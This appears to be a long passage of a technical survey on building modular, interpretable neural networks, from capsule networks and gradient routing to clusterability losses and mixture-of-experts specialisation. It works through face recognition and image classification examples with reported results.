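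In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), Sabour, Frosst and Hinton used a single vector for each capsule. Its length stood for the probability that the thing was present, and its direction for the pose and other properties. To keep the length below 1, they rescaled the capsule's total input s:

v = (|s|² / (1 + |s|²)) · (s / |s|)

An input of length 3 gives an output of length 0.9, and an input of length 0.5 gives 0.2. Each low-level capsule predicts the vector of every capsule above it. If a nose capsule and a mouth capsule predict the same face in the same position, the system strengthens their connections to the face capsule and repeats the calculation a few times. The network misclassified only 0.25% of handwritten digits. But its designers had not assigned a meaning to each number in the vector, so they changed the numbers one at a time and looked at the redrawn digits to see what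 each number affected, such as the thickness of the stroke.

In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) again separated presence from pose, giving each capsule a probability for presence and a 4×4 matrix for pose. They tested the network on photographs of toys taken from directions not seen in training. It misclassified 13.5% of them, compared with 20% for an ordinary CNN, when both networks did equally well on familiar directions.

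Capsules attracted much follow-up work but never became a standard part of large vision systems. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) removed the components one by one and found that the routing step could make the network less robust. Ordinary CNNs that borrowed some of the other components did better. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter and colleagues (2023) argued that the 2017 design probably can't work beyond toy examples. Many of its capsules become inactive during training, and they did not find the hierarchy of parts and wholes that the routing was meant to build. Keeping a part's pose together with its presence may still be a sound idea, but the working versions gave little reason to prefer them on realistic images.

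### One filter, one part

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2018) made a much smaller change to an ordinary CNN. Normally, one filter in the last convolutional layers may respond to both the head and the legs of a cat. They added a filter loss to the training error that pushes each filter towards a single part of a single kind of object.

The filter's output is an n×n map. For each image, the system finds the strongest value in the map and lays a template over it, centred on that point. At a distance d, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, the template's value is

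τ · max(1 − 4d/n, −1)

where τ is a small positive constant. On a 12×12 map, the template is positive up to two steps from the centre, zero at three, and fully negative from six onwards. The system multiplies the map by the template and sets negative results to zero, which removes any response three or more steps away. Another template, negative everywhere, describes what the map should look like for images of other kinds of object. The filter loss is lowest when each map clearly fits one template, so a filter for cats should respond in one place on a cat and nowhere on a cow. Nobody labels the parts. The system assigns each filter to the category that activates it most, and training settles which part it detects.

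The researchers scored each filter by how often its strongest responses overlapped with a named part, such as the head, using whichever part matched best. Across six kinds of animal, the average score rose from 0.495 to 0.770 for the VGG-16 network and from 0.348 to 0.654 for AlexNet. They measured the responses after applying the templates, so some of the improvement may come from deleting stray responses rather than from any change in what the filters learned.

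The effect on accuracy depended on the task. VGG-16's accuracy at distinguishing one kind of animal from everything else on that dataset fell from 98.66% to 95.39%, more than tripling its errors. Its accuracy at classifying the six animals rose from 89.71% to 91.60%, and another network gained eight percentage points. The interpretable versions also had an extra convolutional layer, which may account for part of the gain.

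Yin, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Face Recognition*, objected that the drop in accuracy largely limits the method's practical use. They overlooked the gains with several categories. A stronger reason to doubt that the filter loss would suit faces is that it ties each filter to one category, and in face recognition every person is a category. Yin and colleagues trained one of their networks, which had 320 final filters, on 10,575 people, so if each filter belonged to one person, more than 10,000 people would have no filter.

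In their alternative, all the people share the same filters, and each filter should respond to one area of the face. The researchers added two penalties. The first grows when two filters, or their response maps, resemble each other, which pushes the filters towards different areas. For the second, they covered a small area of each training face with an artificial patch and penalized changes in the 260 of the embedding's 320 numbers that changed least, so that covering an eye would affect only a minority of the 320. The system also keeps only the 24 largest responses, positive or negative, in each 24×24 map and sets the rest to zero before averaging the map into one number of the embedding.

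The filters did spread out. On pictures 96 pixels wide, the average positions of their strongest responses lay about 7 pixels from their common centre in the ordinary network and about 19 pixels in the new one. Each filter's strongest response also stayed closer to one place, but it still varied by about 13 pixels between pictures, so "nose filter" is only a rough name.

| Network | Training | True matches accepted, with 1% of false ones | With 0.1% of false ones |
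|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Ordinary | 74.3% | 49.0% |
| Smaller | Ordinary, with covered faces added | 78.9% | 56.6% |
| Smaller | Both penalties | 79.3% | 60.2% |
| Larger | Ordinary | 94.8% | 86.0% |
| Larger | Both penalties | 94.6% | 87.9% |

These figures are for a standard set of difficult face photographs. Most of the smaller network's improvement came from the covered faces, not the penalties. Still, accuracy did not fall noticeably, and on artificially covered faces the larger network improved from 80.9% to 87.5% at the stricter setting. So filters that respond to separate areas don't have to make a face network less accurate.

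Dividing the network by area is largely unrelated to separating identity from pose. A filter that responds to noses at every angle helps identify the face, but no part of Yin's network is dedicated to estimating head pose.

### Choosing which weights each example may change

Gradient routing is a more general version of the idea behind Kulkarni's altered gradients. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the network's calculation alone and change only how it learns. For each training example, a mask determines which connections pass the correction back. If a is a unit's output and m its mask, the system computes

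output = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The output is a whatever the mask. When m = 1, the weights that produced a receive the usual correction, and when m = 0 they receive none through that unit.

The simplest demonstration by Cloud and colleagues uses an autoencoder for handwritten digits. The encoder turns a 28×28-pixel image into 32 numbers. They reserved the top 16 for the digits 0 to 4 and the bottom 16 for 5 to 9. When the network reconstructs a 3 during training, the decoder receives all 32 numbers, but the gradient reaches the encoder only through the top half. They also added penalties on the size of the numbers and on correlations between the halves.

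To check the split, they trained an extra decoder to redraw all ten digits from the bottom half alone, without letting this training change the encoder. If the bottom half contains no information about 3s, this decoder can't draw them. The table gives the decoder's average error per pixel for several ways of training the encoder.

| How the encoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
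| Routing and both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties without routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Routing without penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing without penalties, a main decoder for each group of digits | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| No routing or penalties, trained only on 5–9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With routing and both penalties, the bottom half was good for its own digits and nearly useless for the others, which the extra decoder drew as almost the same blur every time. This separation was difficult because, as the last row shows, an encoder that had seen only the digits 5 to 9 could still describe 0 to 4 well. Presumably this is because all digits consist of similar strokes. Keeping the 3s away from a set of units therefore doesn't stop those units from representing a 3. The penalty on size helps by discouraging the encoder from recording anything its own digits don't need. The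 researchers call the separation "unnatural" for this task and say that the clearest results depended on their particular settings.

They repeated the experiment with a CNN that sorts photographs into 100 classes, reserving half the channels of its last convolutional layer for 50 of the classes and the other half for the rest. The halves specialised again, but overall accuracy fell significantly. Brief checks suggested that the routing caused the fall.

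These tests measure what another decoder can recover from half the code. Cloud and colleagues tried ablation on other networks. In a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, they sent the corrections for 20 words connected with virology to a reserved group of units and later deleted the group. The deletion alone raised the model's error by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it was no more damaging to virology than to other text. They then trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair it, and on two virology examples to see whether the lost ability would return. After this, the error was 0.18 above its original level on virology and only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The reserved units did hold something specific to virology, but the rest of the network had come to depend on them too.

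Ablation gave a cleaner result in a small grid game, where the researchers routed learning about each of two kinds of target to a separate expert network. When they switched off the expert for the unwanted target, the agent went to the other target. The agent did fairly well even when the system could tell only 1% of the time which target it had reached.

The method's most useful property is that it tolerates missing labels. If routing sends some forest stories to a reserved group of units, those units become good at predicting forest stories in general. They then reduce the error on unlabelled forest stories too, which leaves less for other units to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. When some labels were missing, deleting the reserved units removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than retraining without the labelled ones did. The deletion also made the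 model worse at other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of text routed.

A follow-up, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), reports that a language model fully trained with the original method, gradient routing, had about the same error as a model trained on loosely filtered text had after 20% of its training. The paper proposes masking the gradients of chosen weights instead of the gradients of unit outputs, and reports a better balance between removing the unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest.

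Gradient routing would need some adaptation to work on faces. A digit is either a 3 or a 7, so its label can determine which units receive the correction. A photograph of a face always has both a pose and an identity, so the whole picture cannot be assigned to one of them. A designer could use batches like Kulkarni's, in which only one factor varies, or calculate separate errors for pose and identity and send each to its own units.

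### Deciding on the factors in advance

All of these methods depend on choices made before training. Kulkarni's network required batches in which only one factor varied, and Zhu's required photographs of the same people from labelled viewpoints. Gradient routing requires labels for at least some examples. Zhang's filters need no labels for object parts, but the method assumes that a useful filter responds to one place on one kind of object. Some other methods don't assign a role to each part of the network and only penalise mixing between parts. They need fewer labels, but someone has to work out after training what each part does.

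It would be much cheaper to give a network a pile of ordinary photographs and let it discover pose, lighting and identity as separate factors. Locatello and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general without assumptions about the data or the model. Two factors are enough to show why. Suppose that pose p and lighting q are independent and that each follows a standard bell curve. Define two new numbers:

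u = (p + q)/√2 and w = (p − q)/√2

These are also independent, and each follows a standard bell curve. A decoder that receives u and w can recover p = (u + w)/√2 and q = (u − w)/√2 and then draw the same picture. One network could therefore have a unit for pose and a unit for lighting, while another had two units that each mixed the two equally. Both would produce the same pictures with the same probabilities, so no number of unlabelled photographs could show which code was right. The proof extends this to any number of independent factors and to infinitely many ways of mixing them.

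A proof about all possible data doesn't rule out success on real data, because training methods may happen to favour the factors people want. Locatello and colleagues therefore also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. They found that the random starting point and the training settings often mattered more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the well-separated models without labels.

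Even if a network did find the independent factors, they might not have familiar names. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016), a thesis by Kulkarni's co-author Whitney, gives the example of share prices. The best single factor for predicting them might blend public opinion, consumer confidence and expectations about interest rates. That factor could be fully separate from the others and still be harder to understand than three overlapping ones.

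Choosing the factors by hand avoids this, but the network then separates only those factors. Kulkarni and colleagues put expression in the same 197 numbers as identity, and none of their batches varied expression alone. Nothing in the training therefore kept the network from mixing a person's smile with the shape of the face. Someone who later wanted a separate unit for smiling would have to render new batches and retrain the network.

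## Training a network to divide itself

A designer who assigns the parts of a network in advance has to guess how the work divides. Rueckl and colleagues needed the right proportion of hidden units for shape and for position, and Cloud and colleagues described their own division of the ten digits as unnatural. Training may use better information than the designer has, because it adjusts each weight according to that weight's effect on the error. Interference between two jobs affects those adjustments, whether or not anyone expected it. Several groups of researchers have therefore used training to determine how a network divides.

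Some methods rely entirely on the training tasks to divide the network. Others add a term to the training error that rewards division in general, without specifying what each part should do.

### A network that separates faces from objects

The human brain has a region that responds specifically to faces. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) tested whether this region might exist because processing faces separately from other objects is an efficient way to recognise both. A CNN is useful for testing this idea because it starts with no face region.

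Networks trained only to recognise objects did poorly on faces, and networks trained only on faces did poorly on objects. Features that work for one task evidently help little with the other, so a network trained on both may benefit from keeping the two sets of features separate.

The researchers then trained single networks to recognize both faces and objects. *An optimized solution for face recognition* (Michalowski, 2022) reports that the network was trained to name the person or object in each picture from one mixed collection, with nothing to mark which pictures showed faces. The network was VGG16, a standard CNN with 13 convolutional layers, and it learned 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object.

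To see whether the network had divided itself, the researchers used a lesion test, which is ablation under its medical name:

1. They switch off filters in a layer and record how much each task suffers.
2. They call the 20% of filters whose loss does most harm to face recognition the face units, and choose the object units in the same way.
3. They switch off each group as a whole and test the network again.

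The last convolutional layer has 512 filters, so each group contains about 102. Switching off the face units in this layer lowered accuracy on faces from 92.54% to 30.45%, and switching off the object units lowered accuracy on objects from 52.34% to 21.19% (Miao and Dobs, 2025, *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*).

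These two drops would not be enough to show a division, because a method that picks out the filters most harmful to lose will find a large drop in almost any network, even one in which the same filters serve both tasks. A double dissociation would be stronger evidence. Dobs and colleagues concluded from their own lesions that the network had segregated itself into separate systems for faces and objects, but the separation was not complete. The remaining filters still carried a good deal of information about who was in the picture, since accuracy was 30.45% and guessing among 1,714 people would be right about 0.06% of the time.

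According to Medical Xpress' *The spontaneous emergence of brain-like functional specialization in neural networks* (2022), segregation between the two tasks increased after the first convolutional layers, and features became more specific to one task in later layers. This suggests a compromise between one network and two, in which both tasks can use the same edge and curve detectors and the network can divide once the features become specific.

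Faces may be an unusually favourable case. The researchers found separation to varying degrees in other categories, but it was weaker for food and cars. Faces may benefit from filters of their own because recognising a particular person, unlike telling a chair from a cheeseburger, depends on small differences between very similar pictures. A designer can't assume that any two tasks will separate this far just because a network has to learn both.

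### What happens when the face units are gone

The lesion test shows which filters the trained network uses for faces. To find out whether the network needed those particular filters, Miao and Dobs disabled its face units and retrained it. In some runs they disabled the units only at the start, so training could bring them back, and in others they kept them off throughout. They also varied whether the network retrained on one task or both.

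Face recognition returned to its original level or better whenever the retraining included faces, even if the face units were permanently off. The network also recovered with both the face units and the object units off, together as much as 40% of the layer. A task stayed impaired only if the retraining left it out.

When the units had been disabled only at the start, the network often came to rely on them again. Disabling the original object units after retraining did about as much harm as it had at first. The face units regained their importance more reliably when the network was retrained on both tasks. Miao and Dobs suggest that competition between the tasks leads the network to reuse its specialized units, while a network retrained on faces alone can develop a different solution. They did not identify the filters that took over after permanent damage, so the recovered network may have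 new face-specific filters or may spread the task across many filters.

A map of the modules therefore holds only for one set of weights. An engineer who trains the network further has to locate the face units again, because they may have moved. Deleting them would also be a poor way to remove face recognition permanently, since anyone with enough labelled faces could restore it by retraining.

### Charging for long connections

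Ordinary training divided the network in Dobs's experiment, but nothing in it rewards a tidy division. The face units can be anywhere in a layer, with connections to everything in the next. *Seeing is Believing*, by Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), adds a reward for tidiness, borrowed from biology. Long nerve fibres take up space and energy, so a brain saves both by keeping neurons that work together close to each other. In "brain-inspired modular training", each artificial neuron has a position, and the training error includes a charge for the length of each connection:

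L = L(task) + λ · Σ d(i, j) · |w(i, j)|

Here w(i, j) is the weight between neurons i and j, and d(i, j) is the distance between them. A weight of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.5λ over a distance of 1 and 2λ over a distance of 4. Training keeps the longer connection only if removing it would raise the task error by more than 2λ. Many weights shrink to zero, and most of the remaining connections are short.

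The length penalty has little effect on a useful neuron in the wrong place. Moving its function elsewhere in small steps would weaken good connections before replacements existed, raising the task error along the way. The method therefore also swaps neurons. If two neurons in a layer exchange places and keep their connections, the network computes exactly the same outputs, but the total connection length may fall. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) point out in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* that searching for good swaps takes a lot of computation, which increases with the number of neurons, the number being sorted and the number of layers, so the method searches only periodically during training.

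People can draw the resulting network on a page. In Liu, Gan and Tegmark's small examples, which included simple mathematical formulas, the parts of the problem appeared as visible groups of neurons, although nobody had specified the number of groups. But a visible group is evidence only of structural modularity. To learn whether the group has a single job, someone still has to damage it or trace its calculation by hand. Tracing is feasible for a formula with a few variables and much harder for a face network.

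### Keeping the weights inside clusters

Golechha and colleagues use a simpler charge that needs no positions or swaps. The designer divides the input units and the output units of a layer into k clusters, and training then tries to keep the weights inside them. The measure, called clusterability, is the share of squared weight that connects units of the same cluster:

C = Σ w(i, j)² · same(i, j) / Σ w(i, j)²

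where same(i, j) is 1 if units i and j belong to the same cluster and 0 otherwise. For a layer with two inputs, two outputs and these weights

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 2 |

suppose that input 1 and output 1 form one cluster and input 2 and output 2 the other. The squared weights add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 15, of which 9 + 4 = 13 lie inside the clusters, so C = 13/15, or about 0.87.

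Squaring the weights keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling, and it penalises one large connection between clusters more than several small ones. An earlier version of the measure, in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), adds up the weights themselves, which gives 5/7 for the same layer. If one of the two weights between clusters were −1, the two would cancel and the formula would give 5/5, a perfect score for a layer whose clusters still interact.

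During training, the total to minimise is

L = L(task) − λ · C

so a higher clusterability lowers it. Each weight affects C smoothly, which means that ordinary training can increase C along with accuracy.

Without this pressure, C stays low, although *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that trained networks are typically more clusterable than random ones. With k clusters, random weights give C = 1/k on average. Golechha and colleagues used an algorithm to look for the best two clusters in an ordinary CNN and reached only about 0.6, where chance gives 0.5. With the extra term, the small language model Pythia-70m went from 0.24 to 0.97 with four clusters after only two passes through its new training data.

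Training does not need to start from well-chosen clusters. The researchers tried an algorithm that groups connections whose training corrections are similar, but its advantage disappeared during training, so they divided each layer into equal, adjacent blocks and let the weights adapt. The designer still chooses the number and sizes of the clusters, and training determines only what goes into them.

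### What the clusters do

The 2024 paper reported that the clusters had specialised. The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships, trucks and frogs. The researchers divided one layer of a CNN into four clusters. They switched off three at a time to see which classes the remaining one could recognise, and one at a time to see which classes depended on it. For certain classes, a single cluster was enough, or nearly enough, on its own. The longer version from February 2025 also reported that clusters specialised by class.

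The latest version, revised and retitled in July 2025, withdraws that interpretation. The clusters still differ by class. One is necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, and another handles ships and helps with aeroplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have pointed fronts. But Golechha and colleagues now compare the clusters with blocks of an ordinary network, and those blocks favour particular classes too. Dividing any 64-unit layer into four blocks will leave some classes depending on one block more than another, so the earlier result showed very little about the effect of the loss.

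They found no more specialisation in language models. Clusters in a version of Google's Gemma trained on chemistry questions did not divide the topics between them, and neither did blocks of the ordinary version, which answered the questions better. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, no cluster could handle 80% of the test examples alone. They now conclude that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". They suggest that they may have looked at the wrong level of detail, since a cluster could specialise in a subtask that doesn't match a class or a topic. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), which experimented on even smaller networks, also found that structural modularity does not in general guarantee specialisation.

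All the versions keep a second claim, that modular networks have smaller circuits. A circuit here is the set of connections left after an automatic procedure removes everything the network doesn't need to recognise one class. For the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the ordinary network's circuits were between 33% and 90% larger than the clustered network's. The average was 61.25%, which means clustering made the circuits a bit over a third smaller. For handwritten digits, the ordinary network's circuits were about 38% larger on average. The experiments didn't test whether smaller circuits are easier for a person to understand.

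The circuits may also be smaller simply because the loss has removed connections that would otherwise have been in them. Golechha and colleagues reject this explanation because they count only 1,024 connections between clusters, or 0.37% of the network's 271,424 parameters, which they consider too few to matter. But a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, divided into four equal clusters, has 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 connections inside the clusters and 3,072 between them. That is still only 1.1% of the network, but the circuits are also tiny, at about 1% of the parameters or less. Removing 3,072 connections could therefore shrink them considerably without any deeper reorganisation. Counting the connections between clusters in the ordinary circuits would show whether this explains the difference in size.

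### Counting the patterns

The paper also argues mathematically that modular networks are simpler. In a network that replaces negative values with zero, each unit is either on or off for a given input. As long as the same units stay on, the output is a linear function of the input, which is easy to analyse. The network therefore consists of linear pieces, at most one for each pattern of on and off units. A layer of n units has at most 2ⁿ patterns. Golechha and colleagues argue that dividing the layer into modules substantially reduces this number, because the numbers of patterns in the separate modules are added instead of multiplied.

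The maximum number of patterns in a whole layer is the product of the modules' counts, not their sum. For example, if four units are divided into two modules of two, each module has 2² = 4 possible patterns, which add up to 8. But any pattern in the first module can occur with any pattern in the second, so the layer has up to 4 × 4 = 16 patterns, as many as before the division.

Modularity reduces the number of pieces somewhat when there are few inputs. Suppose the four units receive two inputs, x and y. Each unit switches on along a straight line in the plane of x and y, and four lines in general position divide the plane into 11 regions. If two of the units receive only x and the other two only y, two of the lines are vertical and two are horizontal, so they make 3 × 3 = 9 regions. This is still more than the 3 + 3 = 6 that adding up the modules' regions would give.

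A person who studies the modules one at a time only has to examine the sum of their cases, three in one module and three in the other, instead of all nine combinations. The difference grows quickly with size. Two modules of ten units have at most 1,024 patterns each, or 2,048 in total, compared with over a million for the layer. But the sum is only the right count if the combinations can be ignored. In a network with only one clustered layer, the next layer mixes the modules' outputs again, so the combinations matter there. Golechha and colleagues note that the clusters of successive layers have to line up for a module to run through more than one layer.

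### Letting modules compete for pictures

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, published in August 2026, leave the weights alone. Their method, Sparse Competitive Modules, rewards a network for using different modules on different pictures. It works on one layer at a time:

1. The system divides the units of the layer into K blocks and computes an energy for each, which is the square root of the sum of its squared activations.
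2. It turns the energies into shares that add up to 1, using the same exponential rule as a gating network. A block with a higher energy gets a larger share.
3. The block with the highest energy stays on, and the system sets all the others to zero for that picture.
4. The classification error corrects only the winning block's weights in that layer.

The network selects a block for each picture based on how strongly the block responds to it. There is no separate router, and the class labels play no direct part in the choice.

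Left to itself, this competition tends to collapse. A block that responds slightly more strongly at the start wins more pictures, gets more training, and becomes stronger still, until it wins everything and the rest of the layer is wasted. The training error therefore includes two further terms, both based on entropy, which measures how evenly a set of shares is spread:

H(q) = −Σ qₖ · log qₖ

L = L(task) + α · [average of H(q) over the pictures − H(average of q over the pictures)]

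The first term in the brackets is low when each picture has a clear winner. The second term lowers the total when the blocks share the batch evenly.

Suppose there are two blocks, and one picture produces activations (3, 4) in the first and (0, 1) in the second. The energies are 5 and 1, the shares are 0.98 and 0.02, and the entropy is 0.09. If every picture in the batch has these shares, the average shares are the same, and the brackets come to 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. If every picture has equal shares, they come to 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. But if half the pictures have shares of 0.98 and 0.02 and the other half have the reverse, the average shares are equal, and the brackets come to 0.09 − 0.69 = −0.60. Of the three cases, only the last lowers the error, because each picture mainly activates one block and different pictures activate different blocks.

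In most of the experiments, the modules also compete for units. Rossigneux and Haroun arrange the units in a ring and give each module a soft region with an adjustable width. The total width is fixed, so one module can grow only if others shrink. This arrangement makes the modules more specialised but blurs the boundaries between them, because a unit between two regions belongs partly to each.

The main test used ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and a CNN that ends in three hidden layers of 512 units, called fc1, fc2 and fc3. The table compares three ways of training it, with four modules in fc2. Class-module information measures how well a picture's class predicts which module responds most strongly. It ranges from 0, when the class is no help in predicting the module, to log 4, or about 1.39, when all pictures of a class activate the same module most strongly and each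 of the four modules responds most strongly to a quarter of the pictures.

| Training | Accuracy | Class-module information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.77% | 0.036 |
| Clusterability loss | 57.67% | 0.049 |
| Sparse Competitive Modules | 57.84% | 0.649 |

The method lost about one percentage point of accuracy compared with the ordinary network, while the information was roughly eighteen times as high. Results were similar on CIFAR-100, another dataset with 100 classes, where the information rose from 0.114 to 0.493.

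Related classes, such as different breeds of dog, also shared a module about three times as often as chance would predict. Networks trained separately with 4, 8 and 16 modules produced partly compatible groupings. Of the pairs of classes that shared a module when there were four, 28% also shared one when there were eight, compared with 14% for a random assignment. With the clusterability loss, the figure was 22%, slightly below the 24% expected from random assignment.

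However, the measure favours the method, because the two entropy terms together reward the clear, varied choices that high class-module information requires, while the other two networks never used energy to choose anything. A fairer test is to switch off a module and see which classes lose accuracy. Rossigneux and Haroun assign each class to the module that most often responds most strongly to it, and do the same with four blocks of the ordinary network. They then compare the average loss of accuracy on a module's own classes with the loss on the others.

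| Layer | Training | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fc2 | Ordinary | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| fc2 | Clusterability loss | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 |
| fc2 | Sparse Competitive Modules | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| fc3 | Ordinary | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |
| fc3 | Clusterability loss | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 |
| fc3 | Sparse Competitive Modules | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |

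All figures are in percentage points and come from one training run of each network. In fc2, the gap for Sparse Competitive Modules is barely larger than the gap for the ordinary network, despite the very large difference in class-module information. The fc2 modules are strongly associated with particular classes, but by this measure their contributions are hardly more specialised than those in the ordinary network. In fc3, the gap is nearly three times that of the ordinary network, which is much better evidence of specialisation.

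The clusterability loss does surprisingly well in this test. Its gap is about twice the ordinary one in both layers, although Golechha and colleagues found no extra specialisation in their own networks. Rossigneux and Haroun object that its modules divide the classes very unevenly. In fc3 one module owns 86 of the 100 classes and the others own 4, 8 and 2, so the network is barely divided, whereas competition gives each module between 23 and 28. Still, the small modules seem to matter particularly to their few classes, so the comparison is worth repeating over several runs.

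### When to keep the other modules off

Because only one module is on at a time, each has to work without the others. Rossigneux and Haroun tested how much this matters by training a version with the same two entropy terms but all the modules on. Its energies still sorted the classes, but accuracy fell when they switched to one module per picture after training, because the modules had learned to rely on each other. A network can therefore have recognisable specialists that work poorly on their own, which is a problem for anyone who wants to extract one module and check it.

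The opposite change also hurts performance. A network trained with one module on in each of fc2 and fc3 reached 59.42%, slightly better than the ordinary network's 58.12%, but only 36.24% with all its modules on. The modules that normally stay off evidently produce harmful outputs for pictures outside their specialty.

Accuracy depended somewhat on which layer was divided. Routing in fc1 lowered it from 58.80% to 57.16%, while routing in fc2 or fc3 did not lower it in the same series of runs. Rossigneux and Haroun think that features in fc1 are still too general to divide without losing something useful. This fits Dobs's network, where the face and object systems separated only after some shared processing.

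### Experts that specialise in many things at once

Mixture-of-experts models also choose part of a layer for each input. They are large networks that developed from the gated networks Jacobs, Jordan and Barto designed in 1991. Many current language models use this design to save computation. A layer typically contains between 8 and 128 experts, and a trained router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them.

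Rossigneux and Haroun also tested a trained router in their own CNN. With four modules, it gave about the same accuracy as energy routing (57.6% against 57.9%) and somewhat less class-module information. With sixteen modules, accuracy fell to 51.0% with the trained router, compared with 56.8% with energy routing. A separate router therefore had no advantage, at least in this small network.

Clear specialists are harder to find in language models. Researchers have looked for experts in whole subjects, such as medicine or mathematics, and mostly failed. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde argue in *RouterInterp* (October 2026) that this is because each expert specialises in a collection of narrow, unrelated features. One expert might handle the names of diseases, a particular kind of bracket in computer code and the endings of Spanish verbs.

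To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They described each feature in words and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. A pure specialist's features would all fall into one group, while 20 features scattered at random would cover about 16.6. The average expert's features covered 11.3 groups in one layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a layer of a smaller open model, OLMoE-1B-7B.

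The experts are therefore more coherent than chance but far from having one subject each. The test may exaggerate how scattered they are, because a subject as broad as medicine could easily occupy several of the 50 groups, although eleven is still a lot for one subject.

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce such mixtures. First, unrelated features rarely occur together, so one expert can handle them all with little interference, whereas two closely related features would often compete for it. Second, training pushes the router to use all the experts equally. If a batch of text is mostly about medicine, the router can balance the load only by spreading medicine over many experts. Rossigneux and Haroun's second entropy term applies the same pressure, but a batch of 128 shuffled photographs contains many different classes, so the network can balance the load without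 splitting any one class. If all the photographs were faces, the network would have to divide them by whichever differences were easiest for it to use.

Mixed experts can still be partly explained. In one test, another language model had to predict from a written explanation whether gpt-oss-20b would use a given expert. Explanations that combined several features scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for explanations based on which words the expert usually received. But a long list is a much less convenient explanation than a name such as "pose module".

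### Sorting pictures or dividing a job

This kind of competition, which selects one module per picture, can't readily produce a pose module and an identity module, because every photograph of a face shows both. Gradient routing has the same problem. If only one module is on in the divided layer, that module has to pass on all the information about pose and identity that the later layers need.

A face network trained this way might sort its pictures by angle, with one module for left profiles, another for frontal views and so on, much like the separate detectors that Rowley and colleagues trained for yaw. Each module would still have to identify people, and comparing a profile with a frontal passport photograph would mean comparing the outputs of two modules. The network might instead sort by person or by general similarity between faces. Each module would then estimate pose for its own group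 of people, and an engineer who wanted to correct a pose error would have to repair several modules.

Methods that work on the weights don't have this limitation, since every cluster is active for every picture. One could train a network with separate outputs for pose and identity and use the clusterability loss to keep each output connected to its own cluster through the later layers. Golechha and colleagues did not try this. Their networks classified digits and small photographs, added numbers, or processed text. The designer of such a face network would still choose the two functions by choosing the outputs. With clusters of a fixed size, the designer would also choose how many units each function gets, though training might be able to set this through adjustable widths like those in Rossigneux and Haroun's ring.

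## Sharing one network and separating the functions afterwards

Most of the methods so far put a barrier between functions, such as a separate network, a reserved set of units or a penalty on the weights between clusters. A barrier also stops one function from using what another has learned. This could reduce accuracy, because tasks that use the same face may help each other during training. The barrier may also be unnecessary, because two functions may be separable even when every neuron contributes to both. In that case, someone can train an unrestricted network first and find the parts later.

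### Learning pose to recognise people better

Earlier researchers had trained single CNNs to find faces, estimate pose and locate landmarks together. *Multi-Task Convolutional Neural Network for Pose-Invariant Face Recognition* (Yin and Liu, 2017) used the same multi-task training to improve face identification. Yin and Liu believed they were the first to train a face recogniser with pose, lighting and expression as side tasks.

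Their CNN turns a face of 100×100 pixels into 320 numbers through five blocks of convolutional layers, and every task uses all five blocks. Four separate sets of weights then use the 320 numbers to classify the person, the camera angle, the lighting and the expression. Training minimises

L = L(identity) + λ₁ · L(pose) + λ₂ · L(lighting) + λ₃ · L(expression)

The three λs always add up to 0.1, so identity remains the main task. One version divides the 0.1 equally among the side tasks, and another uses a small extra layer to divide it during training.

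Yin and Liu used all 754,200 photographs in MultiPIE, whereas Zhu and colleagues had used only part of the collection. They trained and tested on the same numbers of people as Zhu's group, and their test set had about 255,000 photographs. The table gives the percentage of photographs in which the network identified the person correctly. "Frontal" means the face is turned by no more than 30 degrees.

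| Trained on | All | Left profiles | Frontal | Right profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity alone | 75.67 | 71.51 | 82.21 | 73.29 |
| Identity and pose | 78.06 | 75.06 | 82.91 | 76.21 |
| Identity and lighting | 77.30 | 74.87 | 82.83 | 74.21 |
| Identity and expression | 77.76 | 75.48 | 82.32 | 75.48 |
| All four, equal shares | 77.59 | 74.75 | 82.99 | 75.04 |
| All four, adjusted shares | 79.35 | 76.60 | 84.65 | 76.82 |

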